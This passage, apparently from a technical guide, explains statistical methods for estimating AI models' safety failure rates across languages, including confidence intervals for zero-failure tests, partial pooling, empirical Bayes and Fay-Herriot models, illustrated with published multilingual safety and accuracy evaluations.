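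*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) describes another option for testers who already believe the rate is close to zero. It reports that adjusted Clopper-Pearson intervals are then shorter than Wilson or Jeffreys intervals and have better coverage, but that coverage may be poor if the belief is wrong. This makes them unsuitable for finding unsafe languages, because those are the languages for which the belief is wrong.

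### Simulations of AI tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the common formulas on simulated AI evaluations ("CLT" stands for central limit theorem). They drew 100 true accuracy rates evenly between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all, and measured the coverage of each type of interval.

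The Wald interval's coverage was too low at every dataset size. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much the average varies, also did badly on small datasets. It gives no useful interval when there are no failures, because every resample then has no failures either. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior (every rate equally likely beforehand) came close to their intended coverage even with very few questions.

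The shortfall from 95% to 92.5% is an average over all possible rates. It understates the problem for safety failure rates, which tend to lie near zero, where the Wald interval is worst. At a true failure rate of 2%, the interval's coverage with 100 items is about 87%, mostly because 13% of such tests show no failures.

Bowyer and colleagues also found that when the uniform prior described the true rates poorly, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, though the problem faded as data accumulated. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at all sample sizes. Wilson intervals did not, because they assume independent items. A tester who writes five variants of each of ten prompts should therefore not expect a Wilson interval for the 50 items to be accurate.

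### When a test finds no failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent items all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 25.9% for 10 items, 11.3% for 25, 3.9% for 75 and 1.0% for 299. These bounds are lower than the upper limits of two-sided 95% intervals because the whole 5% allowance for error goes to one side. Testers should say which kind they report.

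Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. With ten items, the shortcut gives 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%.

An upper bound is a poor estimate of a failure rate. If a team tests 40 languages with ten items each, finds no failures and plans for the upper bound of 25.9% in every language, it will almost certainly greatly overestimate the harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can harm later predictions and decisions. Supposedly neutral priors do not solve the problem, because they can give conflicting estimates. After no failures in ten items, the uniform prior gives an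 average rate of 8.3% and the Jeffreys prior 4.5%. The article recommends a prior based on real information, which for a language could come from results in other languages.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 items with no failures, or 473 items with one failure. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 items with no failures. Good systems will often fail the 299-item test by chance. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing it without a failure.

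Rare failures still matter because deployed systems receive far more requests than testers send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that the difference is often several orders of magnitude, so a behaviour that never appears in testing can appear in use. A system that fails on 0.1% of harmful requests will show no failures on a 75-item test 93% of the time, but will produce about 1,000 unsafe responses to a million such requests.

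Researchers who measure very low rates use much larger samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counted 8 failures in 100,000 responses from one version of a model. At that rate, a test of 10,000 responses would find no failures 45% of the time. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used a million evaluations of maths problems built from templates, and reports an upper limit of 0.00053% on the error rate where it found no errors. Safety testers could generate prompts from templates too, but in most languages they would still need speakers to check the translations and to review enough responses to trust the judge.

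### Six languages, 75 prompts each

Gaikwad's small test is a useful running example because all six languages have the same number of prompts and the counts are public. Each language had 50 "standard" prompts and 25 "contextual" ones, which add background text to the request. The test used Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model well behind current systems, so the results are weak evidence of how safe those systems are.

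| Language | Failures, standard (of 50) | Failures, contextual (of 25) | All failures (of 75) | Direct estimate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 4.9% |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9.3% | 4.6% to 18.0% |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10.7% | 5.5% to 19.7% |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10.7% | 5.5% to 19.7% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9.3% | 4.6% to 18.0% |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6.7% | 2.9% to 14.7% |

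Clopper-Pearson intervals are slightly wider, at 3.8% to 18.3% for Hindi and Yoruba. For English, the one-sided upper bound is 3.9%.

The rates depend on the mix of prompts. Contextual prompts make up a third of the test but produced 24 of the 35 failures. In the five languages other than English, the failure rate was 19.2% on contextual prompts and 4.4% on standard ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate in those languages would have been about 11.8% instead of 9.3%.

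The intervals account for chance in the choice of prompts but not for errors in translation or judging. Gaikwad translated the prompts with NLLB-200, an open model from Meta, and partly checked the translations by keeping only prompts on which two translation models broadly agreed. This changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. However, two models can make the same mistake, and there was no similar check on the judge, Llama Guard 3 1B. Gaikwad regards the rates as a lower bound because prompts adapted to a local setting may expose more failures. The Yoruba results from Akinode and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because the model they tested failed less often on locally written prompts than on translated ones.

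### Which differences the data support

Two failure rates can differ even when their intervals overlap. The English and Hindi intervals overlap slightly, but the data are fairly good evidence of a difference. Because the model had no failures in English, all seven prompts that failed in Hindi passed in English. If the languages were equally safe, each of the seven would have been as likely to fail only in English as only in Hindi. The chance of all seven failing only in the same language would then be 2 × (½)⁷, or 1.6%.

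The same calculation gives 1.6% for Yoruba, 0.8% for both Swahili and Bengali, and 6.3% for Tagalog. Testing five languages against English creates five chances of a false alarm. A simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by five, and at the resulting 1% threshold only Swahili and Bengali differ clearly from English. Tagalog's five failures alone are weak evidence, although Gaikwad's combined comparison strongly suggests that the five languages together do worse than English.

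The data do not support a ranking of those five languages. The largest difference is between Swahili or Bengali, with eight failures each, and Tagalog, with five. Bowyer and colleagues mention an interval for the difference between two rates that combines their Wilson limits. For Swahili and Tagalog, it runs from a failure rate 5.5 percentage points higher in Tagalog to one 13.8 points higher in Swahili. The Bayesian method they prefer draws thousands of plausible rates for each language from its beta distribution and counts how often one language's rate exceeds the other's. With uniform priors, it gives a probability of about 80% that Swahili has the higher rate. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the pair was chosen for its large difference after all the results were known.

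If the true rates were 10.7% and 6.7%, a tester using independent samples would need about 770 prompts per language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same prompts in both languages could reduce that number if prompts that fail in one tend to fail in the other, but Gaikwad's published table does not show which prompts failed.

### When a direct estimate is enough

Government statisticians set rules for publishing direct estimates. The 2017 standards from the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) require a minimum sample size and limit the width of the Clopper-Pearson interval, both in percentage points and relative to the estimate. AI testers have no comparable standard, but absolute and relative width matter to them too.

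A margin of error of five percentage points is useful when the failure rate is around 30% but nearly useless when it is around 2%, so *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends setting the margin in proportion to the rate. For a margin of half the rate, a tester needs about 140 items if the rate is 10%, 750 if it is 2% and 3,060 if it is 0.5%. These are planning figures from the Wald formula, and the tester should still report a Wilson interval.

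A small sample is sometimes enough to decide against a release. If a developer will not release a system with a failure rate above 5% in any language, eight failures in 30 items rule out release, because the lower bound of the Wilson interval is about 14%. For a harm so serious that one failure is unacceptable, a single confirmed failure is enough to stop the release.

Pooling also adds little when a language has enough items to make its sampling error small compared with the real differences between languages. With 670 prompts, as in *AIR-BENCH Live*, a failure rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If true rates typically differ by 8 points between languages, pooling barely improves that estimate. By contrast, with 75 prompts and a rate near 10%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, almost as large as the four-point range of the direct estimates for Gaikwad's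 five languages other than English.

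## Pooling results across languages, step by step

Because chance could explain so much of the variation between Gaikwad's five languages other than English, the results in Hindi carry some information about the rate in Swahili. Partial pooling uses that information. In its simplest form, the predicted value is the mean of all the languages:

pooled estimate = w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × mean

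The weight w lies between 0 (complete pooling) and 1 (direct estimates alone).

### Choosing the weight

The average squared error of the direct estimate is the sampling variance, s², and that of the mean is the between-language variance, t². If the two errors are unrelated and the mean is known accurately, the average squared error of the pooled estimate over all languages is

w² × s² + (1 − w)² × t²

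This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

2w × s² − 2(1 − w) × t² = 0

w = t² / (t² + s²)

At that weight, the average squared error is w × s², so a weight of 0.43 would cut it to 43% of the direct estimate's.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) derives the same weight from Bayes' theorem. It assumes that the true rates follow a normal distribution around the mean with variance t², and that each measured rate scatters around its true rate with variance s². The distribution of true rates is the prior, and the tester estimates it from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (Efron, 2014) describes the essential task of this approach as learning a suitable prior from experience instead of assuming one.

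s² shrinks as a language gets more test items, so pooling moves the estimates for well-tested languages less. Suppose true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around a mean of 10%. Then w is about 0.22 for a language with 10 items, 0.68 with 75 and 0.95 with 670.

This rule assumes that a language's true rate is unrelated to how many items it has. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of these methods in economics, call this assumption "precision independence" and warn that it can be strong. It is doubtful here because languages with little text tend to have both fewer test items and weaker safety training. The formula moves the estimates for these languages furthest, towards a mean that may describe better-resourced languages. In the example above, a language with ten items and a true rate of 30% would get an estimate of about 14% on average.

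### Estimating the two variances

The sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, depends on the unknown true rate p. Using each language's measured rate for p causes the same problem as in the Wald interval. When a language has no failures in the sample, the estimated variance is zero, so w equals 1 and the language's estimate stays at 0%, as if that rate were certain. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, had this problem when all sampled answers in a group were right or all were wrong, and left such groups out of their comparisons. A safety tester cannot do that, because languages with no failures in the sample are common.

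Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate one variance from all groups together and divide it by each group's number of items. For failure rates, a simple equivalent is to use the mean rate as p in p(1 − p)/n for every language. This works well if the rates are similar. But with a mean near 8%, it understates the sampling variance of a language with a true rate of 50% by a factor of about 3.5, and it overstates the variance of a language that almost never fails.

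The between-language variance takes one more step. Direct estimates differ from language to language both because the true rates differ and because of chance, so their variance should be about t² + s². Subtracting s² leaves an estimate of t²:

t² = variance of the direct estimates − s²

If the result is negative, researchers usually set it to zero. When languages have unequal numbers of items, Herlihy and colleagues weight each squared distance from the mean by the number of items. Their formula reduces to the one above when the numbers are equal.

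The subtraction works well in Hull and Kolesár's main example. They estimated how much 172 elementary school grades in one US district raised test scores. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052, so roughly four-fifths of their variance reflected real differences. The variance of the estimates is well measured with so many groups, but Gaikwad's test has only six.

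### All six languages together

The six languages had 35 failures in 450 items, a mean rate of 7.78%. The squared distances of the six rates from this mean add up to 0.008326, and dividing by five (one less than the number of languages) gives a variance of 0.001665. The rest follows from the formulas:

s² = 0.0778 × 0.9222 / 75 = 0.000956

t² = 0.001665 − 0.000956 = 0.000709

w = 0.000709 / 0.001665 = 0.426

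The estimated standard deviation of the true rates is therefore about 2.7 percentage points, and each language's pooled estimate is about 43% as far from the mean as its observed rate.

| Language | Failures (of 75) | Direct estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% | 4.5% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% | 9.0% |
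| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% | 9.0% |

The pooled estimate for English is hard to believe, although the arithmetic is right. If the model failed on 4.5% of English prompts, it would have only about a 3% chance of answering 75 of them without a failure. The estimate is also higher than 3.9%, the one-sided 95% upper bound from the English results alone.

The formula treats the languages as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand suggests that one has a higher or lower failure rate than the others. English doesn't meet this condition, because developers do most of their safety training in English, and Gaikwad ran the test to find out whether harms missed in English appear in other languages. A tester who expected English to be safer should not use Bengali failures to raise the English estimate.

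Including English distorts the other estimates too. English accounts for 73% of the squared distances from the mean, so t² mostly measures the gap between English and the other five languages rather than the differences among those five. English also lowers the mean from 9.3% to 7.8%, which pulls down the estimates for Hindi, Swahili, Bengali and Yoruba. The estimate for a new language with only a few items would also start from 7.8%, although that language presumably resembles the five that average 9.3%.

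### The version for counts

The normal distribution is a rough description of failure rates near zero. The beta-binomial model works with the counts directly. It assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that each language's failures follow a binomial distribution given its true rate. The pooled estimate is then

(failures + a) / (n + a + b)

The prior thus acts like a + b additional items, of which a are failures. The Jeffreys prior used for single languages adds only one item, whereas here the other languages determine how many to add. The mean of the beta distribution is a/(a + b), and its variance is mean × (1 − mean)/(a + b + 1). Setting that variance equal to t² gives

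a + b = mean × (1 − mean)/t² − 1

For the six languages, a = 7.8 and b = 92.2, so a + b is about 100. The English estimate is 7.8/175, or 4.5% again, and the Swahili estimate is 15.8/175, or 9.0%. The weight on a language's own results is n/(n + a + b), which is 75/175, or 0.43. The English estimate is so high because the model added 100 imaginary items, nearly eight of them failures, to the 75 real ones.

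A language with three failures in only ten items would get an estimate of 10.8/110, or 9.8%, barely above the estimate for Swahili.

Matching the mean and variance in this way is called the method of moments. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses it to estimate how often a model in training solves each problem, and finds these estimates more accurate than the raw success rate. An alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. With only six languages, both methods have little data for estimating a and b.

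### What James and Stein proved

Shrinkage has a guarantee that does not depend on the true rates following any particular distribution. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that direct estimates can be improved on when there are several groups, and in 1961 Stein and Willard James published an estimator that does so. The version that shrinks towards the mean of the groups applies to four or more independent, normally distributed estimates with the same known variance. For J groups, its weight is

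w = 1 − (J − 3) × s² / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

with negative values set to zero. Whatever the true values are, the expected squared error of these estimates, added up over all the groups, is lower than that of the direct estimates.

The guarantee applies only to the total squared error across languages, so the estimate for a single language can get worse. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5% in English and 9.3% in the other five languages, and the tester uses 75 items per language and a weight of 0.43. The typical error falls from 3.4 percentage points to 2.1 in each of the five languages, but rises from 0.8 to 4.3 in English. Total squared error still falls by 31%.

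*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) states that replacing a single group's direct estimate with the mean reduces that group's expected squared error only if its true value lies less than one standard error from the mean. Partial pooling reduces the error over a wider range. With a weight of 0.43 on the direct estimate, the limit is about 1.6 standard errors, or 4.9 percentage points when the standard error is 3.1 points. The tester cannot check the condition for any one language, because that would require knowing its true rate.

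Failure counts meet James and Stein's conditions only approximately. Their formula also subtracts three from the number of languages, where the calculation above subtracted one. This raises the weight to 0.66 and lowers the English estimate by almost two percentage points, to 2.7%. Both formulas are standard, and either is a reasonable choice. Their results differ this much because there are only six languages, and the two weights would be nearly equal with dozens.

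A guarantee about the total is useful for some decisions. Hull and Kolesár recommend shrinkage when someone has to make the same decision about many units, such as which of a district's teachers to replace. They also note that shrinkage understates true outliers and isn't needed to estimate one particular teacher's effect. By the same reasoning, a developer deciding which of 40 languages to investigate first may do better with pooled estimates. If the question is whether to release a system in Yoruba, an average gain over 40 languages gives little assurance about the Yoruba estimate, and the decision should rest mainly on the direct estimate and its interval.

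### Five languages and a variance of zero

Leaving English out removes the obvious exception. The other five languages had 35 failures in 375 items, a mean of 9.33%. The squared distances from this mean add up to 0.001067, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.000267. The sampling variance is 0.0933 × 0.9067/75 = 0.001128, more than four times as large, so

t² = 0.000267 − 0.001128 = −0.000861

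A variance cannot be negative. The tester sets t² to zero, w becomes zero, and all five languages receive 9.3%.

The data cannot show that the system is equally safe in these five languages, even though their figures are identical. Tests this small often produce an estimate of zero variation between languages even when the true rates differ. The table gives the approximate probability of this for five languages with 75 items each and a mean rate of 9.3%, assuming independent samples.

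| Standard deviation of the true rates | Chance that the estimate of t² is zero |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 59% |
| 2 points | 43% |
| 3.4 points | 26% |
| 5 points | 13% |

A zero estimate is therefore only slightly more likely when the true rates are equal than when they typically differ by two points. Herlihy and colleagues give the same warning about hospital data. They detected no variation between patient groups in how often a model missed patients who needed care, but they concluded that the samples were too small and did not treat the result as evidence of equal performance.

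The measured rates differ even less than chance predicts. If the true rates were equal and the samples independent, a spread this small would occur about 8% of the time, so luck is a possible explanation. Another is that the languages share the same 75 prompts. An unusually hard set of prompts raises all five rates together, so the languages differ less than they would with five separate samples. Subtracting the full s² then removes too much and biases t² towards zero. Efron calls independent sampling a crucial assumption of empirical Bayes methods and notes that authors often leave it unstated.

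With t² fixed at zero, the formula gives no weight to a language's own results, however many there are. Even 1,000 Tagalog items would affect Tagalog's estimate only through their share of the overall average. The software may also report a small standard error for the common rate, which would make all five estimates look more certain than they are.

### A weakly informative prior

The subtraction gives a single estimate of t², whereas a Bayesian analysis keeps a range of plausible values. It starts with a weakly informative prior, a distribution for t that rules out absurd values but leaves the estimate to depend mainly on the data. It calculates the weight w for each possible t, then averages these weights, giving more influence to values of t that better fit both the prior and the results.

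A common choice is a half-normal prior, the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero. If its scale is 5 percentage points, the tester believes, before seeing the results, that t has a 68% chance of being below 5 points and a 95% chance of being below 10. The table shows the results of using several priors for the five languages.

| Treatment of t² | Average w | Tagalog | Hindi and Yoruba | Swahili and Bengali |
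|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated as zero | 0 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Half-normal prior on t, scale 2 points | 0.13 | 9.0% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| Half-normal prior on t, scale 5 points | 0.22 | 8.7% | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Half-normal prior on t, scale 10 points | 0.26 | 8.6% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| Every value of t² equally likely | 0.54 | 7.9% | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| Direct estimates, no pooling | 1 | 6.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |

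The half-normal priors barely change the estimates, because the five measured rates were already close. Their main effect is to show that the true rates may well differ, which reporting 9.3% for all five languages would hide. With a scale of 5 points, t has a median of about 1.4 points and a 5% chance of exceeding 4.8.

The second-to-last row shows that a flat prior influences the estimate when there are few groups. Treating every value of t² as equally likely puts most of the prior weight on enormous differences between languages, and five languages provide too little data to outweigh it. Kawano and colleagues used a flat prior for their basic model, where 34 groups gave them more information. For a version with several variances to estimate, some from only five categories, they switched to weakly informative priors to keep the estimates stable.

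The tester should use evidence from outside the test to choose the scale. In the African-language test by Akinode and colleagues, for example, the standard deviation between languages was about 8 points on local prompts and 20 on translated ones. A scale of 2 points would assume much smaller differences, so 5 or 10 is easier to defend. The tester should choose the scale before looking at the results and report how the estimates change under another reasonable value.

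A prior on t² does not make the languages exchangeable. With English back in the data and a half-normal prior whose scale is 5 points, the average weight is 0.41 and the English estimate is 4.6%, slightly worse than before.

### Evidence from AI evaluation

Most of the evidence that shrinkage helps in AI evaluation comes from accuracy tests. In the best-known study, Fogliato and colleagues tested four small models from 2023 and 2024 that current systems have long overtaken, including Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. They shrank each topic's accuracy towards a prediction from a regression on features such as the topic's text and the model's confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error of the shrunken estimates was about 30% lower than that of direct estimates and 20% lower than that of the regression alone.

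When every topic had the same number of questions, the median reduction in error from direct estimates was 19% with 10 questions per topic, 16% with 20 and 14% with 50. The regression alone was slightly better than direct estimates with 10 questions, but its error was 52% higher than theirs with 50. Combining the regression with direct estimates protected against a poor regression.

The exception was a set of text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests. There the typical error was about 3.2 percentage points for direct estimates, 4.0 for pooled ones and 14 for the regression. Most topics in BIG-bench have many questions, so the direct estimates were already precise and the regression was too weak to improve them. Fogliato and colleagues also advise against judging the method by average error when only some of the groups matter.

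Herlihy and colleagues studied a simpler kind of AI, a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They repeatedly drew 5,000 hospital admissions from a set of about 74,000 and split each sample into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients. The James-Stein estimator, empirical Bayes and their own regression method were about equally accurate, and all three were much more accurate than direct estimates, especially in small groups.

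Their second dataset shows the drawback. Five commercial speech recognition systems made the most errors on recordings of Black men and the fewest on recordings of white women. The regression method moved the estimates for both groups towards the average, and moved them further when the analysis counted speakers instead of individual recordings, which left fewer observations. The ranking stayed the same, but the systems appeared to perform better for Black men although they had not changed.

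*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fitted beta distributions to repeated attempts at the same questions, using five attempts per question to predict two measures of success over 60 attempts. The average error fell from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4 on a set of 3,600 science questions, and from 12.9 to 4.8 on a set of 30 maths problems. The larger set gives the beta-binomial model far more groups from which to learn the distribution, though the two sets also differ in difficulty and in the models tested. Once there were enough attempts to measure the target directly, an unbiased estimator was more accurate in every comparison. The targets are averages over all questions, so the results support the beta-binomial model as a description of a population but are weaker evidence of its accuracy for any one member.

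Kawano and colleagues more directly tested the method described here. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each, and repeated the sampling 100 times. Direct estimates had a typical error of 8.19 percentage points. Shrinking them towards a common mean reduced it only to 8.04. The typical error fell to 6.75 points when each estimate was instead shrunk towards a prediction based on how earlier models had performed on that type of task.

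## Choosing which languages and data to borrow from

Kawano and colleagues found in an experiment that pooling helped little until they moved each estimate towards its own prediction instead of a common mean. A common mean leaves out what a tester already knows, for instance that a system probably fails more often in a language with little web text than in French. Fay and Herriot's model uses this knowledge by replacing the common mean with predictions from a regression.

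### The Fay-Herriot model

The model describes each language with two equations:

direct estimate = true rate + sampling error (variance s²)

true rate = b₀ + b₁ × covariate + the language's own deviation (variance t²)

With several covariates, the second equation has a term for each. The pooled estimate is the same weighted average as before, except that each language now has its own target:

pooled estimate = w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × (b₀ + b₁ × covariate)

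The weight w is still t²/(t² + s²), but t² is now only the variance between languages that the covariate does not explain.

Software fits the model by alternating between two steps. For a trial value of t², it finds b₀ and b₁ by least squares, weighting each language by 1/(t² + s²). It then adjusts t² until the squared gaps between direct estimates and predictions, each divided by t² + s², add up to the number of languages minus the number of coefficients. If the total is below this number even at t² = 0, it sets t² to zero, with the same drawbacks as in the five-language example.

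Suppose a tester has results for 40 languages whose true failure rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In the regression, the rate rises by 5 points for every tenfold drop in web text, and the residual standard deviation is 3 points. A language with a hundredth of the typical amount of text then has a predicted rate of 15%. The table shows its pooled estimate if the model fails on 10% of its test items, with s² calculated from the predicted rate.

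| Items (failures) | Direct estimate | Shrunk towards the general mean of 5% | Shrunk towards the prediction of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1) | 10% | 6.7% | 14.7% |
| 100 (10) | 10% | 9.2% | 12.9% |
| 1,000 (100) | 10% | 9.9% | 10.6% |

With ten items, the estimate depends far more on the choice of target than on the language's own results. The regression estimate also responds more slowly to new data, because a covariate that explains the other languages well leaves a smaller t², which gives this language's own items less weight. Four failures in the ten items would raise the regression estimate to only 16.6%, slightly less than the 17.1% from shrinking towards the general mean.

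The regression also depends mostly on well-tested languages. In this example, a language with 670 items counts about six times as much in the fit as one with ten, and the languages with the most items usually have the most text. The prediction for a language with very little text may therefore be extrapolated from languages with far more. A straight line can also predict impossible rates, such as the −5% it gives here for a language with a hundred times the typical amount of text. Testers can avoid this by fitting the regression to the log-odds of failure, log(p/(1 − p)), which always convert back to a rate between 0% and 100%.

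### Candidate predictors

| Predictor | How to measure it | Differs between AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Resource level | Number of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | No |
| Script | Writing system | No |
| Language family | Descent from a common ancestor | No |
| Distance in grammar | Differences from English in word order, case marking and similar features, from a database such as URIEL | No |
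| Tokens per word | Number of pieces into which the system splits an average word | Yes |
| General ability | Accuracy or comprehension on harmless tasks in the language | Yes |
| Other results | Failure rates of other systems, or of earlier versions of the same one | Yes |

The last column matters because a property of the language alone gives the same pattern of predictions for every system, so it cannot explain why one system fails in Estonian while its competitors do not.

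### What predicts accuracy

The best evidence on these predictors comes from tests of accuracy, where data are plentiful. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on grade-school maths problems in 15 languages, running 11 of the models both with and without extended reasoning. Native speakers adapted 100 templates to each language, and software filled each template with 20 sets of names and numbers.

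The amount of web text in a language was the strongest language-level predictor of accuracy. A sevenfold increase (one standard deviation) would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 68%. An increase of one standard deviation in grammatical distance from English would lower the same 50% to about 44%. Script added nothing once the other predictors were included. Tokens per word correlated so strongly with grammatical distance (0.8) that the study could not separate their effects. It instead tested whether a language model that used more tokens than other models in a given language was less accurate there, and found no clear effect.

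Together the covariates explained 92% of the variance between languages in average difficulty. They explained only 23% of the model-by-language variance, which arises when particular models do unusually well or badly in particular languages. Both kinds of variation affect tests of a single model. The published variances imply that the covariates explain roughly 60% to 70% of the variation between languages for one model, and that most of the rest is specific to that model. The largest prediction errors were also model-specific. For example, the regression predicted that Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, would score 75% in English, but it scored 23%.

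Enevoldsen and colleagues also left out each language in turn and predicted a model's accuracy in it from the others, with an average error of 5.98 percentage points. Adding results from ten templates in the left-out language reduced the error to 4.19 points. Judging by the published standard errors, ten templates alone would give a typical error of about 5.8 points, so the covariates were about as informative as ten local templates. Combining two independent estimates with errors of that size should give an error of about 4.2 points, which matches the study's result.

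With fewer templates, however, the error rose, to 8.38 points with one template and 7.02 with two. It fell below the starting point only with five. Adding data to a correctly weighted average should not, on average, make it less accurate. A likely cause is that the main model assumes a template is equally hard in every language, so it gives 20 variants of one template far too much weight as evidence about the language. An alternative version of the model showed that template difficulty varies considerably between languages.

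The 63-language analysis by Uppadhyay and colleagues supports the same division. It attributes 79% of the between-language variance in understanding and 92% in reasoning to language features, but the 90% intervals are wide (57% to 93% and 73% to 99%). These figures also describe the languages used to fit the model. A separate machine-learning model's predictions for languages it had not seen were off by about 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning. Particular pairings of model and language still deviated by about 5 points, nearly three times the deviation that remained for languages in general.

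The strongest single predictor in that analysis was how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembles its representation of English. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity was associated with accuracy 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. Measuring the similarity requires parallel sentences but no test results. It also requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial systems.

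Some evidence suggests that language family predicts translation quality. *Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian, 2026) reports a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 204 languages in which family and resource level each predicted quality, but script did not. The test used ten sentences per language. It examined each predictor separately, so some of the apparent effect of family may be due to resource level.

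### Resource level and refusals

Resource level also predicts safety behaviour. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sent 572 harmful prompts in each of 23 languages to three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B). They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl. On average, the models refused 87.9% of prompts in languages with a share above 1%, 78.9% in those with 0.1% to 1%, and 43.9% in those with less than 0.1%. The published rates imply that this grouping accounts for 80% to 90% of the variance between languages in each model.

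Part of that pattern may come from translation and comprehension problems. Google Translate produced the prompts in most of the languages, and an irrelevant reply counts as a non-refusal even if it is harmless. Refusals can also be misleading. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals there depended little on whether the prompt was harmful.

The grouping is also much less informative within the low-resource languages. Qwen's refusal rate in those six languages ranged from 4.4% in Amharic to 43.5% in Yoruba, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, compared with 3 points among the ten high-resource languages. A standard Fay-Herriot model assumes one t² for all languages. Here that estimate would fall between the values for the two groups, so the model would shrink the low-resource estimates too much. Working in log-odds removes most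 of the difference in spread for Gemma but not for Qwen, so it is safer to estimate a separate t² for low-resource languages.

### Relatedness as a source of information

A tester who believes that related languages fail alike can build this into the model in two ways. The simpler one gives each family a shared effect:

true rate = prediction from covariates + family effect + the language's own deviation

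If the family effects have variance f² and the languages' own deviations have variance t², two languages in the same family have a correlation of f²/(f² + t²). Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the tester knows from thousands of items that Hindi's failure rate is 10 points above its prediction. The prediction for Marathi then rises by 5 points, before the tester has looked at any Marathi items.

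A family label is crude, since it treats English and Hindi as being as closely related as Hindi and Marathi. The alternative is a covariance that falls with distance:

covariance between two languages = t² × exp(−distance / range)

The distance between two languages can come from a family tree or a database of grammar. Their correlation can be modeled as falling exponentially with distance, reaching 0.37 at a distance called the range. It is 0.61 at half the range and 0.14 at twice the range. The range has to be estimated from the data, which requires many well-tested languages at various distances from one another.

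Both versions can help only languages that have tested relatives. Four of the eight families in the test by Aziz and colleagues contain just one language each, so a family effect adds nothing to the predictions for Japanese, Korean, Thai or Khmer.

### Do related languages fail alike?

The most quoted figure on this question is from *IndicSafe*, which gave ten models the same 500 prompts in 12 Indic languages. The judge gave all 12 versions of a prompt the same label only 12.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence against borrowing between languages than it appears, because requiring all 12 labels to match is a very strict measure. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree about 12% of the time. The judge also chose between four labels, so a change from "safe" to "refusal" counts as a disagreement even though neither is a failure.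 Judging errors lower the figure further. Even if all 12 responses deserved the same label, a judge that mislabelled one in 20 at random would label them all the same only about 54% of the time.

Agreement on single prompts is also a poor guide to whether languages have similar failure rates, because two languages can have the same rate even when different prompts fail in each. The spread of rates across languages is more relevant for pooling, and it varied widely between models. The share of responses labelled safe had a standard deviation across languages of 5.5 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini and 14 for Cohere's Command A. Qwen 1.5 had the smallest spread, at 4 points, but fewer than 5% of its responses were labelled safe.

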